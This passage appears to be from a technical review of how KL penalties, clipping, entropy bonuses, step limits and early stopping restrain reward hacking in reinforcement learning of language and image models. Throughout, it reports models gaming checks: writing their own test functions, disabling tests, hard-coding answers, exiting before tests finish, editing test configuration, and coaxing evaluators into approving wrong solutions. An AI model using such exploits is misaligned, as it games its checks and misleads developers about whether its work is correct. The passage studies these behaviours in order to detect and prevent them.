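The most direct evidence linking clipping to exploitation comes from image models. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that produce a picture by removing noise step by step. Existing methods had applied GRPO to these models by treating each denoising step much like a token in a language model. *GRPO-Guard* found that the ratios had shifted below 1. In the standard version, no ratio exceeded the upper limit, so clipping never restrained the reinforcement of high-scoring images. The lower limit took effect often, but only at the last step.

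Meanwhile the proxy reward rose and image quality fell. One model, rewarded for rendering text correctly, filled its pictures with text until little else remained. Another, rewarded by a model of human preferences, produced almost the same face every time, on badly proportioned bodies.

Wang and colleagues repaired clipping by centering the logarithms of the ratios on zero and rescaling them so that one clipping range suited every step. They also evened out the size of the gradient between steps. The table compares the original and repaired versions, both without a KL penalty, after the same number of training steps. The gold score averages three separate models of image quality, scaled so that the untrained model scores 1.

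| Image model and proxy | Proxy reward, standard | Proxy reward, repaired | Gold score, standard | Gold score, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, objects and positions | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M, text rendering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5-M, human preference model | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Flux.1-dev, objects and positions | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Flux.1-dev, text rendering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

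In every row, the two versions had about the same proxy reward, but the repaired one had a higher gold score. Slower learning alone doesn't explain the higher gold score, since a model that had learned less would also have a lower proxy reward. Human evaluators who compared 100 pairs of images on two of the tasks also preferred the repaired version.

The repaired version also trained at a lower learning rate, 1e-4 or 2e-4 instead of 3e-4, and had more even gradients, so clipping was not the only difference. In a separate comparison on text rendering, centering the ratios alone significantly reduced the fall in gold score, and rescaling them as well reduced it further, with slightly slower growth in proxy reward. This comparison helps isolate the cause, but centering also changes the gradient, so it isn't a pure test of clipping.

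The repair didn't stop exploitation completely. On the first task in the table, the gold score still ended 11% below the untrained model's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't eliminate exploitation caused by the reward model's own errors. The runs lasted between 480 and 1,860 steps, too short to tell whether the repaired version would level off at a higher quality or reach the same low quality later.

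This fault is unlikely in language models. The average logarithm of the ratio is slightly negative in any model, because it equals minus the KL divergence of the current policy from the sampling policy. The image models had a clipping range of only 0.0001, so this tiny shift was enough to keep every ratio below the upper limit. With a range of 0.2, a shift that small would hardly matter. Training logs for language models should still count tokens above the upper limit and below the lower limit separately, because a single combined count would have hidden the fault in the image models.

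### PPO's indirect limit on distance

The image results are consistent with the remark by Gao and colleagues that PPO's indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. But Gao and colleagues didn't vary the clipping range to test this, and the wider gap between proxy and gold scores in their penalized runs is clearer evidence of harm from the penalty than of a benefit from clipping.

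If the remark is right, the reason may be the kind of error being exploited. A learned reward model can have the sharp peaks that gradient regularization is meant to avoid. Clipping stops pushing the tokens whose probability is rising fastest, so it might keep the policy from climbing such a peak within one batch. The next batch would then bring new scores for nearby responses. The image models also trained against scores with gradual errors, at least when the scores came from the human preference model.

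A function that disables every test has no such peak, and it earns full reward in every new batch. For this kind of exploit, the arithmetic implies that clipping can delay the rise by some tens of batches but not lower the level it reaches. An experimenter could check this in an environment such as *Countdown-Code* by setting β to zero, making several updates per batch, and comparing upper ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.28 with no upper limit. Each setting would need many seeds, since variation between runs could easily hide a 12-batch difference between 0.2 and 0.28.

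## What an entropy bonus restrains

An entropy bonus rewards variety of any kind, without comparing the current policy with an earlier copy of the model, as clipping and the KL penalty do. Developers add it so that the model keeps trying different approaches during training. It can also look like a safeguard, since such a model should be slower to settle on one exploit.

### Entropy and its collapse

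The entropy of a policy is

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y).$$

A policy's entropy is zero when it always gives the same response and highest when all responses are equally likely. For a choice between an honest attempt and an exploit, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a 90–10 split has 0.33, and a 99–1 split has 0.06. Entropy doesn't depend on which response is more common, so a policy that exploits 99% of the time has the same entropy as one that exploits 1% of the time.

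Training code usually calculates entropy over the vocabulary at each token and averages the results. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is 11.5 nats per token, but language models stay far below that. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports about 0.37 nats for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning and 0.018 after GRPO training on maths problems with four updates per batch. Researchers call such a fall entropy collapse.

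Entropy collapses because the policy samples likely tokens most often. When a response succeeds, training makes its tokens more likely and unsampled tokens less likely. Failed responses have the opposite effect. Entropy ended at 0.015 when Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared training on 32 examples with training on 1,000 and found that scarce data makes the collapse worse.

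A model becomes more predictable whether it learns to exploit the proxy or learns a reliable honest method, so entropy collapse is not evidence of exploitation. Collapse doesn't necessarily hurt accuracy either. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the collapsed model averaged 45.0% on five maths benchmarks, and a model whose entropy they kept near its starting level averaged 45.4%.

### A KL penalty toward random text

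Suppose there are $N$ possible responses, and let $u$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each of them a probability of $1/N$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,u)=\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{1/N}=\ln N-H(\pi),$$

and so

$$c\,H(\pi)=c\ln N-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,u).$$

The term $c\ln N$ is constant, so it has no effect on training. An entropy bonus with weight $c$ is therefore equivalent to a KL penalty with weight $c$ and a reference policy that picks responses uniformly at random. This policy contains no information about which responses are acceptable, whereas an ordinary reference policy gives high probability to the kinds of response that developers chose for supervised fine-tuning.

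Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the ideal solution for training with a bonus:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{R(y)/c}.$$

The reference probability no longer appears, so the protection it gave against responses that were rare before training is gone. The table shows the exploit's share in the two-response example, where the reference policy exploits 1% of the time and both weights are 0.5.

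| Proxy reward of the exploit | Exploit share, KL penalty | Exploit share, entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 higher than an honest attempt | 7% | 88% |
| same as an honest attempt | 1% | 50% |
| 1 lower than an honest attempt | 0.14% | 12% |

The table treats each option as a single response, but real code can express either one in many ways, and under the bonus an option's share grows with the number of ways to write it. This heavily favors some exploits. A program that disables its tests can contain almost any other code and still pass, so there are far more ways to write one than to write a correct solution. If the two earn equal rewards, the policy that maximizes reward plus the bonus gives most of its probability to the exploit, however rare the exploit was at the start.

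### The entropy term inside the KL penalty

Expanding the ordinary KL penalty shows that it already includes an entropy bonus:

$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

The last term restrains exploits by subtracting 4.61β from the value of a response that the reference policy gave 1% of the time, and almost nothing from one that it gave 99% of the time. A developer who replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus removes this term, though the bonus still encourages varied responses.

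Some pipelines use both. With a KL weight β and a bonus of weight $c$, the ideal solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+c)}\;e^{R(y)/(\beta+c)}.$$

Adding an entropy bonus with weight c to a KL penalty with weight β multiplies the log-odds between any two responses by β/(β + c), which moves them toward an even split. Suppose the exploit starts at 1% and gets 1 more reward than an honest attempt. With β at 0.5, the KL penalty alone holds the exploit's share to 7%, and adding a bonus of 0.5 raises it to 21%. With β at 0.1, the KL penalty alone fails to contain the exploit, whose share reaches 99.6%, and adding a bonus of 0.1 lowers it only to 94%.

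### Why one coefficient rarely fits

In *Magistral*, Mistral tried an entropy bonus on a 3-billion-parameter model, and its effect depended on the training data. On maths problems alone, entropy fell despite the bonus. On a mixture of maths and code, the same coefficient made entropy explode. Raising the upper clipping limit worked better in both cases, keeping entropy up on maths and letting it decline on the mixture. A KL term, another way to control entropy, mainly hindered training. Telling the model to be "as casual and as long as you want" also raised its entropy. Mistral was trying to improve reasoning and did not measure exploitation.

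An entropy bonus only slightly larger than a harmless one can ruin training. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coefficient of 0.001 without trouble. At 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40, and the model spread the probability of its first token almost evenly over the whole vocabulary and wrote largely meaningless text. The bonus also brought little benefit to justify the risk. In their main comparison, the model averaged 44.5% on maths benchmarks with an ordinary bonus and 44.2% without one.

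Jiang and colleagues blame the entropy bonus's sensitivity on a language model's large vocabulary and long responses. Entropy bonuses come from tasks such as simulated robotics, where a policy controls three to six joints for up to about a thousand steps. A language model chooses among hundreds of thousands of tokens, several thousand times in a row. It can gain entropy most easily by moving probability from a few sensible tokens to a vast number of useless ones. One strange token then makes the next harder to predict, so the disorder builds up along the response. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) argues that this sensitivity is structural and that tuning the coefficient can't remove it.

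As with the KL penalty, the strength of an entropy bonus depends on whether the code sums or averages over tokens. A random text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a total entropy of about 11,500 nats. At a coefficient of 0.001, a bonus on the total comes to 11.5, far more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer, while a bonus on the average per token comes to only 0.0115.

A coefficient that suits the start of a run may not suit the end. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), a GRPO run with a bonus looked stable for 1,500 steps before its entropy spiked. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a fixed coefficient can't adjust as entropy changes during training. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) found that entropy before training varies with the base model, the dataset and the sampling temperature, so a coefficient may not transfer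 between projects either.

Adaptive methods avoid much of this. The Skywork team's rule raises the coefficient whenever entropy is below a target, lowers it otherwise, and applies the bonus only below the target. Jin and colleagues tested the rule with targets of 0.2 and 0.37, and entropy ended at 0.20 and 0.31. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) calculates entropy over a reduced set of tokens, so the policy gets no bonus for spreading probability over the rest of the vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues use a similar restriction, keeping only the most likely tokens at each position. This restriction should also keep the bonus from promoting exploits whose tokens are still very rare. But none of these methods distinguishes an honest response from an exploit that is already common.

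### Committing to an exploit and finding one

In principle, an entropy bonus makes a policy commit less fully to any single exploit, but at realistic coefficients the effect is tiny. Going from an even mix of honest attempts and exploits to exploiting every time lowers entropy by 0.69 nats, which reduces the bonus by 0.0007 at a coefficient of 0.001. In the two-response example, holding exploitation at 88% required a coefficient of 0.5, a hundred times the one that made Qwen2.5-Math-7B produce nonsense.

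The policy can also make up the lost entropy elsewhere. A model that disables the tests in every response can still vary its comments, variable names and function order. An entropy target allows the same substitution. At 0.37 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has about 370 nats of entropy, and the choice between honesty and exploitation accounts for at most 0.69 of them.

A small bonus might matter more once the model uses an exploit in every response. When all the responses in a GRPO group pass, every advantage is zero, so without a KL penalty only the bonus still changes the policy. It could slowly bring back other responses, and any honest solutions among them would earn full reward, so training would not remove them. This would work only on problems that the model can solve, because on the rest the other responses would fail and training would reinforce the exploit again.

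However, a more varied policy samples rare behavior more often, so it may find an exploit sooner. If a bonus raises an exploit's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,024 responses rises from 10% to 64%. The same increase would help the model find rare correct solutions. On a hard problem, finding a correct solution early could give the policy a rewarded alternative to the exploit, so extra variety doesn't always favor the exploit.

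### Experiments that measured exploitation

Çağatan and Akgün ran the most direct test. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using a learned reward model. They added an entropy bonus by subtracting $(c/|y|)\ln\pi(y)$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the length of the summary. They divided by length because a bonus on total entropy would have rewarded long summaries. They tried six values of $c$ from 0.01 to 0.5. To approximate the true reward, they had GPT-4o-mini compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

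At a learning rate of 1e-6, all three models quickly overoptimized whatever the bonus coefficient, while training with a KL penalty remained stable. At 1e-7, the smallest model trained stably and improved, but it did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized with every coefficient, even at a learning rate of 5e-8, and never beat its starting model. In these experiments the bonus was at best a minor limit, and the learning rate mattered much more.

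The comparison with the KL penalty was uneven because the entropy bonus had a smaller weight. The KL weight was 0.05 per nat, with no division by length, while the largest entropy coefficient, divided by the maximum length of 53 tokens, was about 0.01 per nat. A stronger bonus might have had more effect, although the ideal solution suggests that effect would have been more random text.

Çağatan and Akgün also suspect that the bonus made matters worse. Entropy rose in the runs that overoptimized and fell in the stable ones. They note that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, while an entropy bonus gives more reward as the policy's responses become less probable. Rising entropy could also be a symptom, if the policy was drifting into unusual text for other reasons. To separate these explanations, they reversed the sign of the bonus so that it penalized entropy. The smallest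 model then trained stably at 1e-6 with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and at 0.05 it did about as well as with a KL penalty. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve reliably with any coefficient. The reversal therefore supports their suspicion for one model size, and they ran each setting only once.

Liu and colleagues ran a small test on exploits that a model has to discover, training a model on simulated regulations with known loopholes. In three of the environments, the model found an average of 70% of the loopholes without an entropy bonus. With bonus coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, it found 63%, 73% and 67%. The environments seem to have had ten loopholes each, so the largest difference from the result without a bonus is two loopholes out of thirty, and the results don't move consistently in one direction.

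The same experiment also tested different sampling temperatures, which change how varied the responses are but not the training objective. The model found 57% of the loopholes at a temperature of 0.3, 70% at the usual 1.0 and 80% at 1.5. This fits the idea that variety helps a model find exploits, though three environments are too few to establish it. It also suggests that the bonuses changed the variety of the model's responses too little to matter.

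Neither experiment measured how often a model used a planted loophole, such as an editable test file, with and without an entropy bonus. The bonus's effect on the training step at which such exploits begin, and on their final rate, remains untested.

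## Step limits, training pace and early stopping

A step limit ends the run, ideally before exploitation takes over, without changing the optimizer's updates as the KL penalty, clipping and the entropy bonus do. Developers can fix the number of steps in advance, or watch a measurement and stop when it gets worse. A fixed number is simpler, but the step at which exploitation takes over depends on nearly every other setting in the run.

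### What moves the onset step

The largest set of measurements comes from Deng and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on about a thousand LeetCode programming problems. In 305 of their 325 runs, the model could write its own `run_tests` function and earn full reward by passing it. In the other 20, a program needed to pass only the few examples printed in the problem to earn full reward, so the model could hard-code those answers instead of writing a real solution. The default KL weight was 0.001, far too small to hold back either exploit.

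A model's exploitation rate before training did not determine when it reached onset, the step when half of its responses exploit. If each step multiplies the odds of an exploit by 1.05, an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 responses passes one half after 189 steps. One that starts ten times as often passes it after 142, only 47 steps sooner. Halving the learning rate roughly halves the growth in log-odds per step, so the rarer exploit would take about 378 steps. This calculation leaves out chance, competition from honest solutions, and the spread of an exploit from one problem to another. Any of these could explain why Deng and colleagues saw a model with a higher starting rate reach onset later.

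Most of Deng and colleagues' recipes used a learning rate of 7e-5. At 3e-5, most runs seem never to have reached the onset of exploitation, but a lower rate slows honest learning too. They compared accuracy before onset only across different prompt orders, so their results don't show whether a slower run has learned more by the time exploitation takes over.

The effect of any step limit depends on the learning rate schedule. Deng and colleagues used cosine decay, which lowers the rate along a curve over the planned length of the run. If the rate ends at zero, the first half of the run accounts for 82% of the learning rate summed over all steps. At step 200, a run planned for 400 steps is at half its peak rate, while a run planned for 800 is still at 85%. A developer who finds that 400 steps are safe and then plans 800 therefore also changes the learning rate during the first 400.

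Exploitation began earlier with more responses per prompt, probably because a rare exploit turns up sooner. With 16 prompts per step, going from 16 to 64 responses per prompt raises the chance of sampling a 1-in-10,000 exploit from about 2.5% to 10% per step. GRPO's scaling partly offsets this. If an exploit is the only success in a group of $G$ responses, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, but the objective averages over the group, so the exploit's weight in the update is 0.24 in a group of 16 and 0.12 in a group of 64. Quadrupling the number of responses therefore about doubles the average push toward a rare exploit in each step. Each step also requires generating four times as many responses, so exploitation may begin after fewer steps but more total computation.

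Prompt order had a large effect on the onset of exploitation at no extra cost. Deng and colleagues compared four ordinary orders (random, easiest first, most exploited first and most exploited last) with four designed by hand and selected with a simulator. In real runs, onset came 96.6% later on average with the selected orders. Putting the easiest prompts first, a common choice, led to earlier onset than many of the other orders. It leaves the hard problems together at the end, where few honest solutions compete with the exploit.

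The 96.6% figure may understate the delay, because a run that never reaches onset counts as reaching it at the last step. With a decaying learning rate, though, an exploit that appears late may just have too little time, and too small a step size, to spread, so such runs don't prove that a good order caps exploitation.

The simulator helps developers choose a budget before they train a large model. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and anything else. At each simulated step, it samples responses and uses effects estimated from real runs to adjust these probabilities, including those for other prompts. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model. Its predictions of the larger model's median onset were then off by 11.3% on average, about half the error of predictions from five real runs of the larger model. The ten small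 runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while five runs of the larger model for each of the eight recipes would take nearly 2,000.

The median onset is too late for a training budget, because half of all runs reach onset before it. Deng and colleagues also predicted the 20th percentile, and four in five runs pass that point without reaching onset. Even that limit is too late for a developer who wants a clean model, because half of the responses already exploit at onset. That developer would need a much lower threshold, perhaps 1%. The method also requires a detector for the right exploit. In the runs with visible examples, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first, but stored answers, which were much rarer at that stage, eventually dominated.

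### When exploits are common from the start

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 20 rounds of GRPO were enough to make a model exploit a faulty checker in almost all its responses. The task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the model could pass by copying it. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% exploits and 40% failures, so about 30% of its responses should have been correct when reinforcement learning began. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4% of its responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

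Let $p$ be the share of responses that the checker accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are exploits. If the checker never rejects a correct response, the true success rate is $p(1-q)$. Suppose training raises $p$ from 60% to 70%. If $q$ also rises, from 10% to 15%, the true success rate increases from 54% to 59.5%. If $q$ instead rises from 50% to 60%, the true success rate falls from 30% to 28%.

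The paper's simulations of a simpler choice problem followed this pattern. When $q$ started at 10%, correctness rose throughout the run. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning, so the best number of steps was zero. The language model also started with $q$ near 50%, which suggests that a shorter run would only have reduced the damage. Developers should therefore estimate $q$ before choosing a step budget, especially if their fine-tuning data might contain exploits, as the data in *Countdown-Code* did.

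### When exploitation settles

Longer runs don't always bring more exploitation. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes 400-step training runs of Qwen3-4B on two sets of coding problems. Before training, the model solved 49% of the problems in the easy set and 20% of those in the hard set. The paper counts a run as exploiting once exploits outnumber correct responses. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard set reached that point, compared with six of ten on the easy set, and exploitation began about 70 steps later on the easy set. Extending the easy runs to 800 steps hardly changed exploitation or accuracy.

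If the easier problems had only delayed exploitation, some of the four clean runs should have shown it within another 400 steps. The easier problems therefore seem to have limited exploitation, at least over this period. A likely reason is the way GRPO calculates advantages, which rewards an exploit most when no other response in its group succeeds. In a group of 16 responses, eight honest solutions reduce the advantage of a single exploit from 3.87 to 0.88.

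With only ten runs per setting, the difference between six and ten could partly be chance. The training also included a KL penalty. The researchers extended only the easy runs, so it is unknown whether longer training would have changed the hard ones. Still, the result fits the earlier onset that Deng and colleagues saw when easy problems came first. Easy problems may help most when honest successes on them continue throughout training.

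### Limiting one reward instead of the whole run

To avoid reward hacking, DeepSeek limited the number of training steps only for preference-based rewards. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and used these rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek trained the earlier R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps, using only fixed rules for correctness and format.

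The other limits on the policy were loose. In the first stage of R1's training, the KL weight was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy every 400 steps. The clipping range was 10, so a token with a probability of 1% could rise to 11% within one batch before clipping took effect. DeepSeek kept most of these settings for the second stage, so the short exposure to the reward models was probably the main restraint on exploiting them.

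This arrangement lets developers train for a long time on rewards they trust and only briefly on those they don't. The order also matters, because a policy that learns to exploit a reward model early can build on that for the rest of the run. The 400-step figure is not a general rule, because it depends on DeepSeek's settings, which included 512 responses per step and, in the first stage, a learning rate of 3e-6. DeepSeek's reward model, which was trained on 66,000 preference pairs, might also have failed later with more data or sooner with less.

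### Stopping on a withheld evaluator

A developer who can't predict the onset step can stop when performance gets worse, but the proxy reward won't show when that happens because it keeps rising while the true reward falls, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. *EvalStop* (2026), a study of early stopping on shared RLHF platforms, notes the same problem with training loss, which never rises in healthy or exploiting runs.

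*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves a more general result by comparing two worlds with the same prompts, checker and starting model. Every response the checker accepts is correct in one world, but half are wrong in the other. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so the responses, rewards and gradients have the same distribution in both worlds, and any alarm based on these records alone goes off equally often in both. To detect exploitation, developers need information about correctness from another source, such as hidden tests, a stronger judge or a person who can recognize a disabled test.

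Early stopping also requires frequent evaluation. *EvalStop* generated a workload of training jobs and found that early stopping saved 24% of the computation when jobs were evaluated every 5% of the planned run. Evaluating every 30% saved less than 1% because it detected the decline too late. The right interval depends on how quickly exploitation spreads. If exploitation goes from rare to dominant in 50 steps, an evaluation every 100 steps could miss the whole rise.

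Early stopping with a detector can do better than a KL penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model did better than one trained with the same reward model and a KL penalty. The result agrees with Gao and colleagues, who compared the penalty to early stopping. It is harder to reconcile with the experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, where a penalty improved results even though all the runs stopped early.

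Early stopping preserves a good checkpoint but leaves the flaw in the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward for each solution depended on how an evaluator model answered questions about that solution. Late in training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get a "yes" from the evaluator for wrong solutions. Stopping based on validation accuracy avoided the collapse but, according to the paper, "does not fix the underlying vulnerability". Giving the evaluator the true answers for 1% of the prompts also prevented the collapse and allowed training to continue.

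*Verifier Errors in RLVR* also reports a test of using true labels during training. The researchers labelled a random quarter of the accepted responses as correct or incorrect and adjusted each update to make the known exploits less likely. With this adjustment, 95.2% of the final model's responses were correct, compared with 2.2% without it. A developer with few reliable labels may therefore benefit more from using some of them in training than from using them all to decide when to stop. Some labels should still be kept out of training, because those used in it can no longer serve as an independent check.

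### A stopping rule with a proof

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls. The rule requires a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward, but no measurement of the true reward itself. The paper describes a policy by its occupancy measure $\eta$, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The expected reward is the total after multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action in that situation. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and the angle between two such directions measures how much the reward functions differ.

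Early in training, the policy can move straight in the direction of the proxy reward. Eventually it reaches a boundary, because frequencies can't be negative and must sum to a fixed total. It then has to move along the boundary, at an angle to the proxy direction, so the proxy reward rises more slowly for the same distance. The true reward may start to fall if its direction and the policy's new direction are on opposite sides of the proxy direction.

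Let φ be the angle between the direction of travel and the proxy, and θ the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. The true reward can then be up to φ + θ away from the direction of travel, and it falls if that angle is more than 90 degrees. This becomes possible when cos φ < sin θ, which gives the rule. Stop as soon as

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1})-J(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|}<\sin(\theta)\,\|R\|,$$

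where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $R$ is the proxy's direction, after removing any part that can't affect the ranking of policies. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below half its maximum. If θ is 10 degrees, training can continue until it falls below 17%.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. The true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, but never fell when the rule was used. However, the rule lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule has to stop training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if the actual one is still rising. In the four-fifths of experiments where full optimization caused no decline, stopping early could only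 reduce the true reward.

The guarantee depends on θ, the developer's assumption about how far the true reward can be from the proxy. If the actual distance is greater, the policy may end up as bad as one trained without the rule. The researchers suggest estimating θ from expert judgments or from the data behind the reward model. If the optimizer doesn't follow the smooth path that the theory assumes, the rule may stop training at a worse point than necessary, but the true reward still won't fall.

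The rule is poorly suited to language models. Their occupancy measures cover every possible sequence of tokens, so developers would have to estimate distances from samples, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. The angle also doesn't account for how rarely a model produces an exploit. For example, a prompt might have a huge number of possible responses, of which the checker accepts one correct program and 99 exploits. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is then about 84 degrees, and the rule would stop training almost immediately, even if the model had never written one of the exploits.

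### Signs that come before exploitation

A model may show that it understands an exploit before using it often. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for such signs while training coding models, mainly a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The tests had three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before the tests finished, or change the configuration of the testing software.

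At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same set of programs and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the task. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers. The researchers counted exploitation as sustained once at least 25% of responses exploited the tests in each of two consecutive evaluations.

| Approximate step | What happened |
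|---|---|
| 27 | score for judging correctness passes its threshold |
| 47 | score for predicting the tests' verdict passes its threshold |
| 100 | true reward peaks at 0.49 |
| 103 | score for reasoning about exploits passes its threshold |
| 124 | combined score passes its threshold |
| 164 | sustained exploitation begins |

Reasoning about exploits appeared about 60 steps before sustained exploitation, and the combined score gave about 40 steps of warning. Both signals came after the true reward had peaked, too late to stop at the best checkpoint. Between the peak and step 164, the model wrote more programs that passed the flawed tests but only part of the full test suite. These programs don't count as exploits under the paper's definition, but they lower the true reward. A developer who watched only for exploits would therefore have stopped later than one who checked programs against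 a withheld test suite.

The combined score is most useful when exploitation is still rare. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of responses exploited the tests, those with high scores reached an exploitation rate of 37% within 20 steps. Checkpoints with low scores reached only 25%, even though 15% to 30% of their responses already exploited the tests. Reading the model's ordinary reasoning would have given less warning, since about a third of the exploit recognition that direct questions revealed was missing from it.

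The thresholds come from these runs, and Beigi and colleagues chose the loopholes themselves. Developers of a new pipeline would have to set the thresholds using earlier runs in which the model exploited loopholes, and they would need example programs for exploits they may not know about. Ackermann and colleagues associated a growing gradient norm with errors in the reward model. Recording the norm requires no such examples and adds almost no overhead, but nobody seems to have measured how much warning it gives in coding tasks.

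Beigi and colleagues also tested what happens when developers act late. At step 180, when 40% of responses exploited the tests, they switched the reward to the full tests. Exploitation fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model's answers to the direct questions showed almost as much understanding of the exploits as before. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests. Sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to appear the first time.

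A step budget measured on a fresh model is therefore far too long for a model that has already learned to exploit. If developers stop a run after exploitation begins, returning to a checkpoint from before the warning signs is probably safer than fixing the reward and continuing, especially if the environment may still contain other loopholes.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers often save checkpoints throughout a run and pick one afterwards. This is like early stopping in hindsight, and it depends just as much on the measure used to choose the stopping point. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on two tasks, counseling patients and writing stories. For each task, a reward model supplied the proxy reward and an external benchmark approximated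 the true reward.

With the reward model alone, the proxy reward rose throughout while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. The checkpoint with the highest proxy reward came near the end, after much of the decline. By then, about 60% of the counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost all of the stories contained the word "galactic". The training algorithm limited changes from the sampling policy and included a KL term like Moonshot's, but these did not prevent the decline.

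The researchers compared this with their own method, Dynalize. Every five steps, another language model examines 32 recent responses and can write a penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to score highly. A judge then checks each new response for every listed habit and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each one it finds.

| Training | Counseling, best checkpoint | Counseling, step 200 | Writing, best checkpoint | Writing, step 200 |
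|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Choosing the best checkpoint avoids the decline, but on both tasks it still gives a worse model than the last checkpoint with Dynalize. Early stopping can only select from the models that a run produces. Dynalize changes the reward, so the policy can keep improving after the point where the original reward would have started making it worse.

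The comparison could be biased, because GLM 5.2, the language model that wrote the penalties, also judged the counseling benchmark. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation with Kimi K3 as the judge. The final scores were 3.54 with the reward model alone and 4.06 with Dynalize, so Dynalize's advantage doesn't depend on using GLM 5.2 as the judge.

An average score can also hide exploitation that has already begun. One of the five qualities the counseling benchmark rates is whether replies sound natural and avoid repetitive formulas. On this measure, the best checkpoint from training with the reward model alone scored 3.29, compared with 3.66 for late checkpoints with Dynalize. The gap in clinical accuracy was much smaller (3.66 compared with 3.73). A developer who cared mainly about natural conversation might have chosen a different checkpoint.

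Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes a model look better than it is. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Developers can correct for this by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts. They should not use that second test for later decisions, since choosing among many runs by the same test slowly turns it into another proxy.

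### What happens as runs get longer

A step limit protects a model only as long as developers follow it, and they often have good reasons to keep training, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3. Continuing is sensible when the measure of performance is reliable, but a flawed reward that is still rising encourages developers to continue too.

Dynalize made longer training worthwhile, but it may not have removed the need for a step limit. By step 200, its counseling score was 0.12 points below its peak with GLM 5.2 as the judge and 0.07 points below with Kimi K3. Part of each drop is probably noise, since the highest score in a run is usually partly luck, and 200 steps are too few to tell whether the rest is a slow decline. Dynalize also can't penalize a habit until it appears in the responses, so each exploit has some time to spread.

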